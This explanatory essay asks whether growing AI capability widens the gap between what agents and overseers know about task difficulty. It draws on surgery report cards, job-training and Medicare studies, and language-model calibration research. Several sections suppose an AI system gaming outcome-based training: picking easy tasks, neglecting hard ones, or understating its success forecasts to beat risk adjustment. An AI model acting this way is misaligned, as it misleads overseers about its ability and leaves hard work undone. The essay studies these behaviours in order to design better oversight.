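# Does growing AI capability widen the gap between what agents and overseers know about task difficulty?

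## How private knowledge of difficulty makes choosing easy cases pay

Cream-skimming means raising a measured result by taking easy cases and avoiding hard ones, without doing better work. It can happen wherever one party, the agent, does tasks and another, the overseer, judges it by the results. The agent may be a person, an organisation or an AI system. The overseer is whoever sets the tasks, measures the results and pays or trains the agent, along with any tools and models that help. Task difficulty is how likely a given agent is to fail at a given task. If the agent can tell easy tasks from hard ones better than the overseer can, it can improve its record without becoming more skilled. AI developers now train many systems on measured results, which raises the question of whether this advantage grows as the systems become more capable.

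Driving lessons give an everyday example. In Great Britain the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) keeps watch on instructors through their pupils' driving tests. Under the rule in DVSA's *The test of continued ability to instruct (standards check)*, the agency looks at four indicators over a rolling 12 months, and an instructor who trips three or more of them has to teach a lesson in front of an examiner. The indicators are the average number of driving faults, the average number of serious faults, how often the examiner had to intervene physically, and the pass rate. When Great-Rex (2021), in *ADI standards checks*, explained the scheme to instructors, the pass-rate trigger stood at 55% or below, and the average for instructors who displayed their certificates was 52%. So the average instructor was already on the wrong side of that one. (The agency loosened the two fault triggers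 in May 2023, according to DVSA's *Approved driving instructor (ADI) standards check* (2021).)

One instructor who specialised in anxious pupils and pupils with special needs commented under the post that the logical course was now to take on only "natural" drivers. Another asked why the agency made no allowance for differences between pupils, given a difference of about 7% between men's and women's pass rates. The agency replied that instructors adapt their teaching to each pupil and present only those they think ready. This is partly right, since an instructor can hold a slow learner back until the pupil is good enough, but a third commenter objected that nervous pupils who are ready in lessons still fail on the day. None of this is evidence that anyone turned a pupil away, but instructors have an incentive to do so, because after a few lessons they have a fair idea who will pass, while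 the agency sees only the result. The agency also sees that result only if the instructor's certificate is on display in the car, which in principle gives the instructor a second way to choose which results count.

### Risk adjustment and its limit

The usual remedy is risk adjustment, which compares each result with the result expected given the overseer's estimate of the case's difficulty. New York State Department of Health's *Adult Cardiac Surgery in New York State 2013-2015* (2018) describes a long-running version for heart surgery. Hospitals send the state about 40 facts about each patient. A statistical model uses the relevant ones to estimate the patient's probability of death, and a hospital's expected death rate is the average of these probabilities across its patients. The state then divides the hospital's observed death rate by its expected rate and multiplies the result by the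 statewide average.

The adjustment can reverse a comparison. In 2015 Maimonides Medical Center lost 3.14% of its bypass patients and Bassett Medical Center lost 2.70%. Maimonides had much sicker patients, with an expected rate of 2.28% against 1.02%, and after adjustment its figure was 2.14% and Bassett's 4.13%. (Bassett did only 74 of these operations, and two patients died, so chance could easily account for its number.)

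*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) points out that analysts can adjust only for characteristics they observe, while doctors are likely to know more than even a detailed database holds. A record may correctly list diabetes but not show that this patient's diabetes is unusually severe. A surgeon who notices can decline the patient, which improves the surgeon's adjusted death rate. New York excludes patients in cardiogenic shock (dangerously low blood pressure before the operation) from its published figures, partly because registry data do not always show how great the risk is. This excluded 610 operations in three years. The state also wanted surgeons to be able to accept such patients without worrying about their published results.

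Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018) argue more generally, in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, that an overseer finds it harder to predict how a well-informed agent will game incentives, and so harder to deter the gaming. Public programmes that pay by results, including welfare-to-work schemes, have repeatedly faced this problem.

AI developers set up a similar arrangement when they use outcome-based training, which rewards an AI system for measured results regardless of how it reached them. *VeriGate* (2026) contrasts two kinds of reward. An outcome reward gives a whole attempt a single score, typically based on whether the final answer is correct, while a process reward scores each step. Outcome rewards are reliable and hard to cheat as long as the program that checks the answer is trustworthy. But checking answers offers no protection if the system has some say in which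 tasks it attempts and picks easy ones, because every success it records may be genuine.

### Two arguments about capability

One argument is that agents' advantage over overseers will grow as the agents become more capable. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed*, model AI agents that choose which contracts to accept. An agent's estimate of its own ability is generally more accurate than its reputation, because reputation rests on public information and the agent can add its private history and its own experiments. They also cite work suggesting that larger models judge their own confidence better, a claim that goes back to experiments in 2022. Developers may deliberately speed up this improvement. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a model to judge, before answering, whether it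 will succeed, while trying to preserve its ability to solve the problems. If models keep getting better at this and overseers do not, agents will have more room for cream-skimming. That condition is the argument's weak point, because Zhang and colleagues assume that outsiders have only public information and do not measure what a well-equipped overseer could find out.

The opposing argument starts from that weak point. An overseer can use a model as capable as the agent, or even a copy of it, and give it information the agent never sees, such as a reference solution or the results of a hundred other systems on similar work. The overseer then has a difficulty predictor, a model that estimates task difficulty without asking the agent or running it on the task. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) does this for coding, and finds that the state of the code repository, the tests and the known solution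 all help to predict an agent's success beyond what the problem statement reveals. On this view, better models help both the agent and the overseer, so the agent's lead need not grow. *AutoDataBench* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. Five frontier agents had to write tasks that a target model would solve only some of the time. Although they could read the target's past behaviour, between 75% and 85% of the tasks they delivered missed the required difficulty. Writing a task to a set difficulty is probably harder than rating an existing one, so this doesn't refute the argument, but it suggests that a capable model is not automatically a good judge of what another model finds hard.

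Both sides could be right about the trend they describe. Agents may get better every year at predicting their own performance while overseers get better at predicting it too, in which case the difference between their forecasts is what matters.

### Measuring the knowledge gap

The knowledge gap is how much the agent's information improves on the overseer's forecast of the agent's success. Let p be the probability that the agent succeeds at a task given the agent's information, and q the same probability given the overseer's information. Both apply to the task, not to a particular answer. Because a model's output varies from one try to the next, *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes confidence in one response from expected success on the question, which is what p measures.

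A simple risk-adjusted score counts a success as 1 and a failure as 0, then subtracts q. (New York divides instead of subtracting, but the idea is the same.) On a task with q = 0.9, success scores only 0.1 and failure scores −0.9. The agent's expected score on a task is p − q, so if it knows q, it gains by taking tasks where p exceeds q and leaving the rest. If the two sides have the same information, p equals q everywhere, and choosing tasks doesn't change the expected average. Fong (2007) likewise observes in *Evaluating Skilled Experts* that perfect risk adjustment would in theory remove surgeons' incentive to select patients, but assumes that in practice the surgeon always knows more than whoever keeps the score.

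The gap would be of little use if nobody could measure it, since p and q depend on what is in someone's head or someone's model. The Brier score gets round this. It is the mean squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (0 or 1), and lower is better. Suppose the agent knows everything the overseer knows and perhaps something more. Write y for the outcome. On a single task the overseer's squared error minus the agent's is

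(y − q)² − (y − p)² = (p − q)(2y − p − q).

Given what the agent knows, y is p on average. Putting p in place of y turns the second bracket into p − q, and the whole expression into (p − q)². Averaging over tasks gives

overseer's Brier score − agent's Brier score = mean of (p − q)².

So a researcher can collect forecasts from both sides, wait for the outcomes and subtract.

Suppose a category of tasks has a 50% pass rate because half the tasks pass 80% of the time and the other half 20%. The agent can tell which are which, but the overseer knows only the category, so q is 0.5 for every task. The overseer's Brier score is 0.25 and the agent's is 0.16, a gap of 0.09, which is 0.3 squared. An agent that takes only the easy half scores 0.80 − 0.50 = +0.30 per task, so it looks much better than its peers even though it did the tasks no better than they would have.

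If the overseer now gets a tool that labels each task easy or hard and is right 75% of the time, three quarters of the tasks labelled easy pass at 80% and one quarter at 20%, so q becomes 0.65 for that label. For tasks labelled hard, q becomes 0.35. The gap falls to 0.0675, and the half of tasks that are actually easy now score +0.225 on average. The best picks are now the easy tasks that the tool mislabelled as hard, each worth 0.80 − 0.35 = +0.45.

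| Overseer's information | q | Knowledge gap | Average score on the easy half | Score on the best picks | Share of all tasks that are best picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category only | 0.50 | 0.09 | +0.30 | +0.30 | 50% |
| Labels, 75% accurate | 0.65 or 0.35 | 0.0675 | +0.225 | +0.45 | 12.5% |
| Labels, 90% accurate | 0.74 or 0.26 | 0.0324 | +0.108 | +0.54 | 5% |
| Labels, always right | 0.80 or 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | none stand out |

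The last two columns matter if the agent can choose its tasks. Suppose it needs only ten tasks out of a hundred and can see the labels. With no tool, it averages +0.30. With the 75% tool, about twelve easy tasks are mislabelled, so it can choose ten of those and average +0.45. With the 90% tool, it finds only about five mislabelled easy tasks at +0.54, takes correctly labelled easy tasks at +0.06 for the rest, and averages +0.30 again. In this example, the tool must be more than 90% accurate before a very selective agent is worse off than with no tool, even though the 90% tool shrinks the knowledge gap by nearly two thirds.

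Much of that depends on the agent seeing the labels. If the overseer keeps them private, the agent can only pick easy tasks without knowing their labels, and earns +0.225 or +0.108 on average. Ederer and colleagues study a similar remedy, in which the overseer hides how heavily each of two jobs will count. They find that this can curb gaming by a better-informed agent, but it also exposes the agent to more risk.

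If the overseer asks the agent for p and uses the answer as q, an agent that knows this does best by calling every task nearly hopeless, because its score is the outcome minus q. Under a reward based on the Brier score, by contrast, a forecaster does best by reporting what it believes. An overseer who wants honest forecasts therefore has to reward the forecast separately and keep the agent from gaining elsewhere by understating p.

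### When each side knows something the other does not

So far we have assumed that the agent knows everything the overseer knows. This is often false, particularly if the overseer has the reference solution or the hidden tests, and the subtraction can then be badly misleading.

In a hypothetical set of coding tasks, success depends on two independent factors, each favourable half the time. Only the agent knows whether it is familiar with the programming library, and only the overseer knows whether the hidden tests are lenient. Tasks pass 90% of the time when both factors are favourable, 50% when one is, and 10% when neither is. Each side can therefore forecast only 70% or 30%, and both have a Brier score of 0.21, so comparing their scores shows no gap. Yet if the agent takes only tasks with familiar libraries, its pass rate is 20 percentage points above the overseer's forecast, because that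 forecast doesn't account for the library. The mean squared difference between the two forecasts, (p − q)², is 0.08, which doesn't measure this advantage either.

The measure that works follows the definition of the knowledge gap, which is how much a forecast combining what both sides know improves on the overseer's alone. Here the overseer's forecast has a Brier score of 0.21 and the combined forecast has 0.17, so the gap is 0.21 − 0.17 = 0.04, or 0.20 squared. In practice, an evaluator can fit a model on past tasks with both forecasts as inputs, then check on new tasks whether the agent's forecast improves the prediction.

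Overseers can keep up with agents only if they have all the relevant information about task difficulty that the agents have. Even if an overseer's forecasts are more accurate overall, an agent that knows one relevant thing the overseer doesn't still has an advantage in choosing easy cases.

### Why ranking tasks matters more than rating them

A good forecast requires two skills, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match actual frequencies, so about 70% of the tasks that a forecaster puts at 70% succeed. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to tasks that succeed than to tasks that fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures calibration by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of successes. It measures discrimination with AUROC, the area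 under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the share of all success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The Brier score reflects both skills.

An overseer who says 50% for every task in the example category is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which task to pick. An agent that can tell the easy half from the hard half has an AUROC of 0.80 (counting ties as half), which is below 1 because luck also affects which tasks it passes. Suppose this agent overrates itself and states 95% for the easy tasks and 55% for the hard ones. Its calibration is now poor, since it expects to pass three quarters of the tasks and passes half. But it still ranks the easy tasks above the hard ones, so its AUROC is unchanged, and if told to choose the best ten of a hundred tasks, it still chooses ten easy ones.

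If the same agent is instead told to accept anything above a fixed cut-off of 50%, it accepts all hundred and gains nothing from what it knows. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) observed something close to this. They offered language models a series of coding contracts that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, chosen so that each model could do about half of them. All the models overrated themselves, and some took on far too many contracts. Where profits rose with experience, it was mainly because the models accepted fewer contracts; they had barely improved at telling good ones from bad. This kind of overconfidence only weakly protects the overseer, because a model can correct it just by becoming pickier.

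Overconfidence also distorts the measurement. With forecasts of 95% and 55%, the agent's Brier score is 0.2325. Subtracting this from the overseer's 0.25 gives a gap of 0.0175, but the true gap is 0.09. This can be corrected by replacing each stated probability with the agent's past success rate on tasks where it stated that probability, before comparing the scores.

AUROC averages over all pairs, but only the top of the list matters to an agent that picks ten tasks. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) adds a measure that fits this case better, which compares the success rate among the 10% of samples with the highest confidence to the overall success rate. This measure still doesn't isolate the knowledge gap, because an agent may rank tasks well merely by telling a routine category from a difficult one, which the overseer can also do. Only the ability to rank tasks that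 the overseer rates as equally difficult helps the agent beat a risk-adjusted score.

Unlike the agent, the overseer needs accurate values of q more than an accurate ranking of tasks, because q enters the score as a number. If q is 0.2 too low for some kind of task, every agent that does such tasks gets an unearned 0.2, however well the overseer ranks them. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) warns that a difficulty predictor's AUC (the same measure, computed here on predicted agent responses) can stay high even when its estimates of task difficulty are poor. A high reported AUC is therefore weak evidence that an overseer can adjust scores fairly.

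### The two conditions for harm

Cream-skimming requires that the agent know more than the overseer about which tasks are difficult, and that it be free to choose among them. If the overseer knows as much as the agent does, choosing easy tasks doesn't raise the agent's risk-adjusted average. An agent that can't choose has to attempt every task it is given, even if it knows exactly which ones it will fail.

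Dranove and colleagues give two reasons why doctors might avoid sick patients even without knowing more about them than the analysts do. The first is that a weak surgeon does nearly as well as a good one on healthy patients, so treating them hides the weakness. This still involves a gap in knowledge about difficulty, because difficulty depends on the agent, and surgeons know more about their own skill than the analysts do. The second reason requires no such gap. If results on sick patients are more variable, a surgeon who fears a run of bad luck may avoid them even when the adjustment is right on average, though an agent that cares only about its average score would have no such motive.

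Choosing easy cases can also help. Fong notes that a sick patient may be better off if a poor surgeon declines the case and a better one takes it. Similarly, an overseer may be better off if an AI system hands back work it would have done badly. Selection does harm when the hard task goes undone, or when the overseer mistakes a record of easy tasks for evidence of ability.

Agents that cannot refuse hard cases can still choose to neglect them. *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* (2013) uses the term "parking" for when providers in welfare-to-work programmes accept the hard-to-place clients assigned to them but then offer them no services. An AI system that has to accept every task can do much the same by giving up early on the ones it expects to fail, if nothing stops it.

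## Public programmes paid by results

Governments have paid providers by results for decades, and some improved their estimates of difficulty along the way, so we can check whether cream-skimming fell when the overseer knew more. The evidence is limited. In two of the best-known cases, the incentive changed while the overseer's information either stayed the same or changed at the same time, so these cases are mainly useful for judging how much cream-skimming to expect in the first place.

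### Stronger incentives

In the Netherlands, the benefit administration contracted private firms to find work for unemployed and disabled people. The older contracts typically paid half the fee regardless of the outcome and the other half if the client got a job. From 2003 the administration phased in contracts that paid only for placements, and by 2005 these made up more than half of all contracts. *Cream Skimming, Parking, and Other Intended and Unintended Effects* compares the types of client that moved to the new contracts with the types that did not, using data on nearly 244,000 clients in about 8,500 groups between 2002 and 2005.

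Firms had limited room to choose their clients, because they won a contract for a group before they knew who would be in it. They could send back clients they considered unsuitable, but a firm that sent back too many risked losing future contracts. On average, firms returned about 2% of clients. The new contracts raised this share by 0.6 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although the rise among disabled clients was 1.4 points and statistically clearer. Another 14% of clients never started for other reasons, and the new contracts raised that share by a weakly significant 2.3 points. Some of these people had found work on their own, but firms may have quietly discouraged others.

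The stronger incentive raised job placements by 2.1 percentage points from an average of 34%, though all of the gain was in jobs with contracts of six to twelve months. Nobody recorded how much help each client received, so the study had to test indirectly for parking, the neglect of hard cases. If firms concentrate on their easiest clients, those who find jobs should find them sooner. There was no clear sign of this overall, but disabled clients who found work did so nearly a fifth sooner under the new contracts. This is consistent with parking, but also with firms working faster for anyone they could place.

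Selection looks more serious in heart surgery. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations in December 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in November 1992. Dranove and colleagues studied the effect using 1987 to 1994 records from Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. They compared bypass patients, whom surgeons can turn down, with heart attack patients, who go to hospital whatever surgeons prefer. They measured how sick patients were by hospital spending in the year before admission. Relative to other states, this spending fell by about 4% to 5% among bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania but did not fall among heart attack patients. So the people having operations were healthier, even though the population at risk was not. In a survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of cardiac surgeons said they accepted only healthier candidates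 because of the published death rates.

Heart attack patients in the two states had more bypass operations after the report cards, but the whole increase went to people who had not been in hospital the year before. Patients who had been in hospital did worse, with their rate of readmission for heart failure rising by about two percentage points from a base of 9.4%. Deaths within a year among bypass patients fell by about one percentage point, so anyone who looked only at those patients would have concluded that surgery had improved. The one real benefit was that more of the sickest patients went to teaching hospitals.

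The published death rates were risk-adjusted from the start, so the study compares adjusted scores with no scores. It is good evidence that adjustment based on detailed clinical records did not stop selection, but it doesn't show whether better adjustment would have reduced it. It also doesn't measure how much surgeons knew that the state didn't, because the state could probably see some of what made these patients healthier.

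### Adjusting the targets

The US job-training programme created by the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 is a closer parallel. The more than 620 local agencies that ran it had money for only 1% to 3% of the people who qualified, so they had a great deal of choice over whom to enrol. The Department of Labor judged them partly on the share of trainees in work 13 weeks after leaving, and lowered an agency's target if it enrolled people who were harder to place. In 1992–93, an agency that enrolled only high-school dropouts had a target 18.4 percentage points below that of an otherwise identical agency that enrolled none. By 1998–99, the difference was 6.6 points.

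The department estimated these allowances by regression on earlier trainees' results. The allowances varied erratically from one two-year cycle to the next, partly because the characteristics were too closely correlated for the regression to separate their effects. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008), in *Curbing cream-skimming*, treated these changes as a natural experiment, using records of about 680,000 trainees from 1993 to 1998.

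Agencies responded to the allowances. When the allowance for a demographic group rose by one standard deviation relative to the others, the group's share of trainees rose by about 0.1 percentage points. This figure is small because the average agency had 291 such groups. Courty and colleagues calculate that the same rise in the allowance for women would increase women's share by about 15 points. But the people an agency added were weaker candidates, and the group's employment rate fell by about two points. The researchers infer that caseworkers had been taking the most promising members of each group first, which required them to know something about applicants that the group labels did not capture.

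The authors call a problem of two points second-order, because employment rates across groups had a standard deviation of 43 points. This comparison probably means little, since much of that spread is likely to be luck. The outcome for a single trainee with a 68% chance of a job (the average in the data) already has a standard deviation of 47 points, and many groups must have been tiny, since the median group had an employment rate of 100% and the group at the lower quartile had 0%.

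The two-point figure also understates how much the added people differed from the others, because they made up only part of the group. If women's share of trainees rose from 66% to about 80% and their average employment rate fell by two points, the added women would have been about 11 points less likely to have a job than the women already there. But some of that difference may not have been private knowledge. The researchers built their groups from only some of the characteristics in the official formula and left out disability, for example, which the department did allow for.

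In the published version of the study, Courty, Kim and Marschke (2011) kept the conclusion that adjustment curbs cream-skimming across groups but leaves some potential for it within them. The damage may have been limited in any case. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, in *The Performance of Performance Standards*, found that the efficiency gains or losses from cream-skimming in this programme were small. The rewards were also modest, averaging about 7% of a successful agency's budget. Courty and colleagues also cite earlier research in which caseworkers favoured applicants with the worst prospects, apparently out of a "social worker mentality".

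### Finer risk adjustment in Medicare Advantage

The job-training allowances changed largely by accident, but in Medicare the overseer learned more. Older Americans can use traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for each service, or join a private Medicare Advantage plan, for which the government pays the insurer a fixed amount per member. Insurers must accept every applicant in their area. Until 2000 the payment depended on where members lived, their age and sex, and a few similar facts, which explained about 1% of the variation in people's costs. A minor reform that year raised this to 1.5%. In 2004 the government began phasing in a formula that also used about seventy disease categories from the previous year's medical claims and explained 11% of the variation.

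Brown, Duggan and colleagues (2014), in *How does risk selection respond to risk adjustment?*, studied what this did to selection. They start from the observation that healthy people all cost about the same, while the costs of sick people vary widely. Their example has three equally common types of patient and an insurer that can't refuse anyone but can spend money on advertising or benefits that attract one type.

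| | No conditions | Cancer in remission | Cancer in treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of care | 5 | 6 | 13 |
| Cost of attracting this type | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Payment without risk adjustment | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Insurer's profit | 2 | 0 | −7 |
| Payment with risk adjustment | 5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Insurer's profit | −1 | 1.5 | −5.5 |

Without adjustment, the insurer recruits healthy people, and the government overpays by 3 for each of them. With adjustment, healthy people are no longer worth attracting, so the insurer recruits cancer patients in remission. The government pays the average rate for all cancer patients, which is 3.5 too much for each patient in remission. Adjustment does make the government's estimates more accurate, with the mean squared difference between payments and costs falling from 12.7 to 8.2. But the government loses more money because the insurer can pick out the people for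 whom the formula is most wrong. An agent can similarly pick easy tasks that a difficulty predictor has mislabelled as hard.

Whether the reform saves money depends on how much costs vary among cancer patients. If the two kinds of patient cost 7 and 12 instead of 6 and 13, the insurer still seeks out those in remission, but the overpayment drops to 2.5 and the reform saves money. In the real data, costs varied widely among sick people. An insurer that avoided the costliest tenth of people whose predicted cost was twice the average would gain over $5,000 on each of the rest. For people at half the average, the overpayment could not exceed $3,500, because a person's cost cannot be less than zero.

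To test the model, Brown and colleagues used a survey of roughly 11,000 Medicare members a year from 1994 to 2006, linked to medical claims. The government had no cost records for people in private plans, so the researchers compared the costs of people who stayed in traditional Medicare with those of people who later joined a plan, using the joiners' last year before switching. The data included about 1,500 such switches.

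Before 2004, the people who switched had cost $2,847 a year less than those who stayed, and this difference hardly changed afterwards. But their risk scores, which are predicted costs relative to an average of about one, now made them look sicker than before. The scores had been 0.305 below those of the stayers, and about a third of that gap disappeared. The switchers now cost about $1,200 less than their scores predicted. When the researchers applied the new formula to people who had switched in the earlier years, it predicted their costs about right. So the formula stopped working once plans had a reason to attract different people.

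It is harder to establish whether the government ended up paying more. Brown and colleagues used death rates as a stand-in for costs, since these are available for everyone. Members of private plans were about 1.4 percentage points less likely to die in a given year, both before and after the reform. The old risk score accounted for roughly three quarters of that advantage, and the new one for less than 30%. They converted this drop into an extra $317 a year in overpayment per member from selection alone. In another calculation, they found that overpayments rose by $1,500 to $2,000 for new members and fell by $700 for existing members, who were more numerous. These estimates have wide margins of error.

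In an earlier working paper, Brown and colleagues stated that overpayments rose, and put them at $30 billion in 2006. In the published abstract, they report only no evidence of a net reduction, which seems the right strength of claim. Evidence on the following years is mixed. One analysis of all Medicare members found about as much selection in 2007 and 2008, while another found less. By then the government was overpaying plans by 13% to 14% across the board, which would make insurers less choosy under the authors' model.

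Brown and colleagues could not determine how insurers select customers when they have to accept everyone, but they give one example of how it might happen. The new formula put breast, prostate and colorectal cancer into one category, although treating breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less than treating prostate cancer. After the reform, women in this category became more likely to join private plans, while men did not. The government knew everyone's sex, but its formula did not allow the cost of this category to differ between men and women. An overseer can evidently leave room for selection by not using a relevant fact it already has.

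Some of the selection also came from patients' own choices. Healthy people were happier in private plans than sick people, who were more likely to leave. But insurers did not obviously treat sick members better or worse after 2004, so these choices don't readily explain why the pattern changed.

The finer formula also gave insurers a reason to record more diagnoses, because a diagnosis now raised the payment. The government found that insurers documented conditions more intensively than doctors in traditional Medicare did, for example by writing "diabetes with complications" where others wrote "diabetes". Fong describes something similar in New York, where hospitals reported far more coexisting illnesses once the adjustment counted them.

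The second problem came from updating the formula. The government re-estimated it using people who remained in traditional Medicare. If plans attract the cheapest patients with some disease, those left behind are more expensive, so the next version of the formula pays plans even more for that disease. Brown and colleagues suggest that the government should watch for groups that leave traditional Medicare unusually fast and cut what it pays plans for them. In job training, updating tended to shrink the allowances instead, because the department estimated them from people whom agencies had chosen. An agency that picks the most employable dropouts makes dropouts in general look easier to place. Courty and colleagues mention an old explanation for the shrinking allowances, which is that agencies got better at selecting on things the formula left out.

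### How much did the agents know?

None of these studies asked caseworkers or surgeons to predict each person's outcome and then checked the predictions. The Dutch firms probably knew fairly little, because they had only a few weeks between receiving a group and starting work with it. For American caseworkers, the only evidence is that employment rates fell when they enrolled more of a group. This shows that they knew something, but gives a poor idea of how much.

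The best figures are for health insurers. Brown and colleagues cite literature reviews that conclude insurers can predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation in people's costs. If insurers also know whatever is in the government's formula, the knowledge gap is the share of variation they can predict minus the share the formula predicts. The gap was at least 19 to 24 percentage points under the old formula and at least 9 to 14 under the new one. So the reform may have cut the gap by about half, and what insurers still knew beyond the new formula predicted about as much of the variation as the formula itself.

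That much private knowledge partly explains why Medicare had more trouble than the job-training programme. Insurers also had claims data on their own members that the government lacked, and stood to gain thousands of dollars from a well-chosen patient. In both programmes, agents stopped avoiding people with a given disadvantage once the overseer paid properly for serving them. Agents then had reason to look for the easiest people within each category, so the overseer benefited only if the remaining differences within categories were small or hard to exploit.

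### Designing around the gap

Fong treats the surgeon's superior knowledge as permanent and looks for the best way to score surgeons despite it. In the model, a surgeon is either good or bad and knows which. Surgeons can improve their results by steering risky patients away, though this has some downside for them, and it improves bad surgeons' results more. Patients are worse off when a good surgeon turns them away but better off when a bad one does. The overseer therefore wants to discourage only good surgeons from turning patients away, but doesn't know which surgeons are good.

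The solution is to offer a set of contracts from which good and bad surgeons will choose differently. The good surgeon's contract is based on a running score. Each new result counts heavily at some levels of the score, which helps to tell good surgeons from bad, and counts for little at others, so that a surgeon has less to gain by avoiding a risky patient. The score can eventually lead to tenure or dismissal, and even a good surgeon can be dismissed through bad luck. If bad surgeons are able to improve, the best contract for them is a mentorship programme of fixed length.

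This depends on some strong assumptions. The overseer must commit to the rule permanently, without renegotiating or making exceptions. Money plays no part, which Fong considers realistic for healthcare. Fong also assumes that good surgeons want exactly what is best for patients, in order to find the most that any scoring system could achieve. A good surgeon who cared mainly about reputation would be much harder to restrain.

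Ederer and colleagues rely on the agent's dislike of risk instead. In their model, an agent divides effort between two tasks and knows which is easier. The overseer doesn't know this and wants a balance of both. If the pay for each task is fixed and public, the agent concentrates too much on the easier one. The overseer can draw up two pay schedules, each favouring a different task, and choose between them at random after the agent has done the work.

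Suppose one task will pay 3 per unit of work and the other 1, and a coin toss decides which task pays more. An agent that puts ten units into its easier task earns either 30 or 10. One that puts five units into each earns 20 for certain. The average is the same, so an agent that dislikes risk has a reason to split its effort, while an agent that cares only about its average pay will still do the easier task. Outcome-based training that maximises an AI system's average reward would give it no reason to dislike this risk, so the coin toss would do little to stop it from favouring the easier task.

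Even with a cautious agent, the overseer has to pay higher wages to make up for the uncertainty the random scheme creates. Ederer and colleagues show that the random scheme beats every transparent one in their model when the agent finds one task only slightly easier than the other. It also does better if chance has little effect on measured performance and the agent is very averse to risk, or if chance affects both measures in nearly the same way. A transparent scheme does better if the agent has no private knowledge to exploit, isn't cautious enough to work on both tasks, or serves an overseer who doesn't much mind an unbalanced result. Their comparison covers only schemes in which pay rises in a straight line with measured performance. More complicated contracts might do better, but they are hard to design and for the agent to understand.

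## The 2022 experiments on self-knowledge and model size

A language model can forecast its success on every question in a test, and researchers can check thousands of these forecasts against the results, whereas they usually have to infer what caseworkers or surgeons knew from whom they chose. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) made the original case that larger models forecast better. It used four models from the AI company Anthropic, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Most of the experiments used models trained only to continue text, without the further training that turns such a model into an assistant. The longest tasks were school maths problems and single Python functions, so the paper is the starting point for the claim about agents but did not test it.

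The first experiments tested calibration. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probabilities that larger models assigned to the options closely matched how often those options were right, and the match improved with model size. But replacing the last option with "none of the above" made even the largest model much less accurate and worse calibrated.

For questions without answer options, the researchers had a model generate an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. P(True) is the probability that the model gives to "true". These estimates improved when the model could compare the answer with others it had generated. Solved examples in the prompt also helped, but they mostly improved calibration and did little for AUROC.

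P(True) got better with size on almost every task. Answers that a model rated above 50% were more likely to be right than its answers in general, and this difference grew with size, which is evidence of better discrimination between right and wrong answers. Larger models improved even though they had a harder job judging themselves, since small models' answers were easier for models of every size to judge than large models' answers. The Brier scores are less useful here because the small models got nearly every coding and maths problem wrong, and a model that always fails can get an excellent score by always predicting failure.

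The researchers also tested a cruder signal, how much a model's answers vary when it is asked the same question many times. A model that doesn't know the answer should give a wider variety. On coding problems, this signal predicted success less well for larger models, because they found many different correct solutions.

### Predicting success from the question alone

A model can estimate P(True) only after it has produced an answer, so P(True) could help an agent decide which finished work to submit, but not which tasks to take on. Choosing tasks requires a forecast based on the question alone, which Kadavath and colleagues call P(IK), the probability that "I know". P(IK) corresponds to p in the knowledge gap, the agent's probability of success at a task.

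The researchers first tried having the model state a percentage in words. Early trials were disappointing, so they added a value head, a small extra output that turns the model's internal state at the end of the question into a probability. To train it, they had the model answer each trivia question 30 times, with randomness so the answers varied. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, they put the question in the training data 20 times labeled "I know" and 10 times labeled "I don't know".

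They then adjusted the whole model to minimise the cross-entropy loss. For a forecast P, this loss is −log P if the label is "I know" and −log(1 − P) if it is "I don't know". In the example, the average loss over the 30 copies is

−(2/3) log P − (1/3) log(1 − P),

which is lowest when P is 2/3. The training therefore pushes the forecast towards the model's actual success rate on that question.

On new trivia questions, the larger of the four models made very well calibrated forecasts, while the smallest models' forecasts were less well calibrated. The researchers also tested the trivia-trained models on arithmetic, Python functions, and LAMBADA, a test in which the model supplies a missing word at the end of a passage. Discrimination, measured by AUROC, generally improved with size on all three of these unfamiliar kinds of task.

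But the forecasts transferred unevenly. The table shows results for the 52-billion-parameter model when trained on trivia alone and when trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python and LAMBADA. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Test | AUROC, trivia training only | AUROC, four-task training | Brier score, trivia training only | Brier score, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
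| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

In arithmetic, the trivia-trained model already ranked questions very well. Its Brier score was poor because its probabilities were off, and wider training mainly fixed that. An agent picking the ten arithmetic problems it thought it was most likely to solve would have done fine without the wider training. On LAMBADA, the model gave almost every passage a low probability, and its Brier score of 0.431 was far worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. It also ranked passages not much better than chance, so an agent would have chosen badly. Wider training raised AUROC on GSM8K from 0.624 to 0.752 without using any GSM8K problems, although the forecasts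 went from mostly too low to too high.

These AUROC figures are higher than they would be if Kadavath and colleagues had scored single attempts. They counted a question as known if the model got it right more than half the time, which removes most of the effect of luck. The agent in the earlier example that could tell easy tasks from hard ones had an AUROC of 0.80 on single attempts, but it would have a perfect 1 by the 2022 method.

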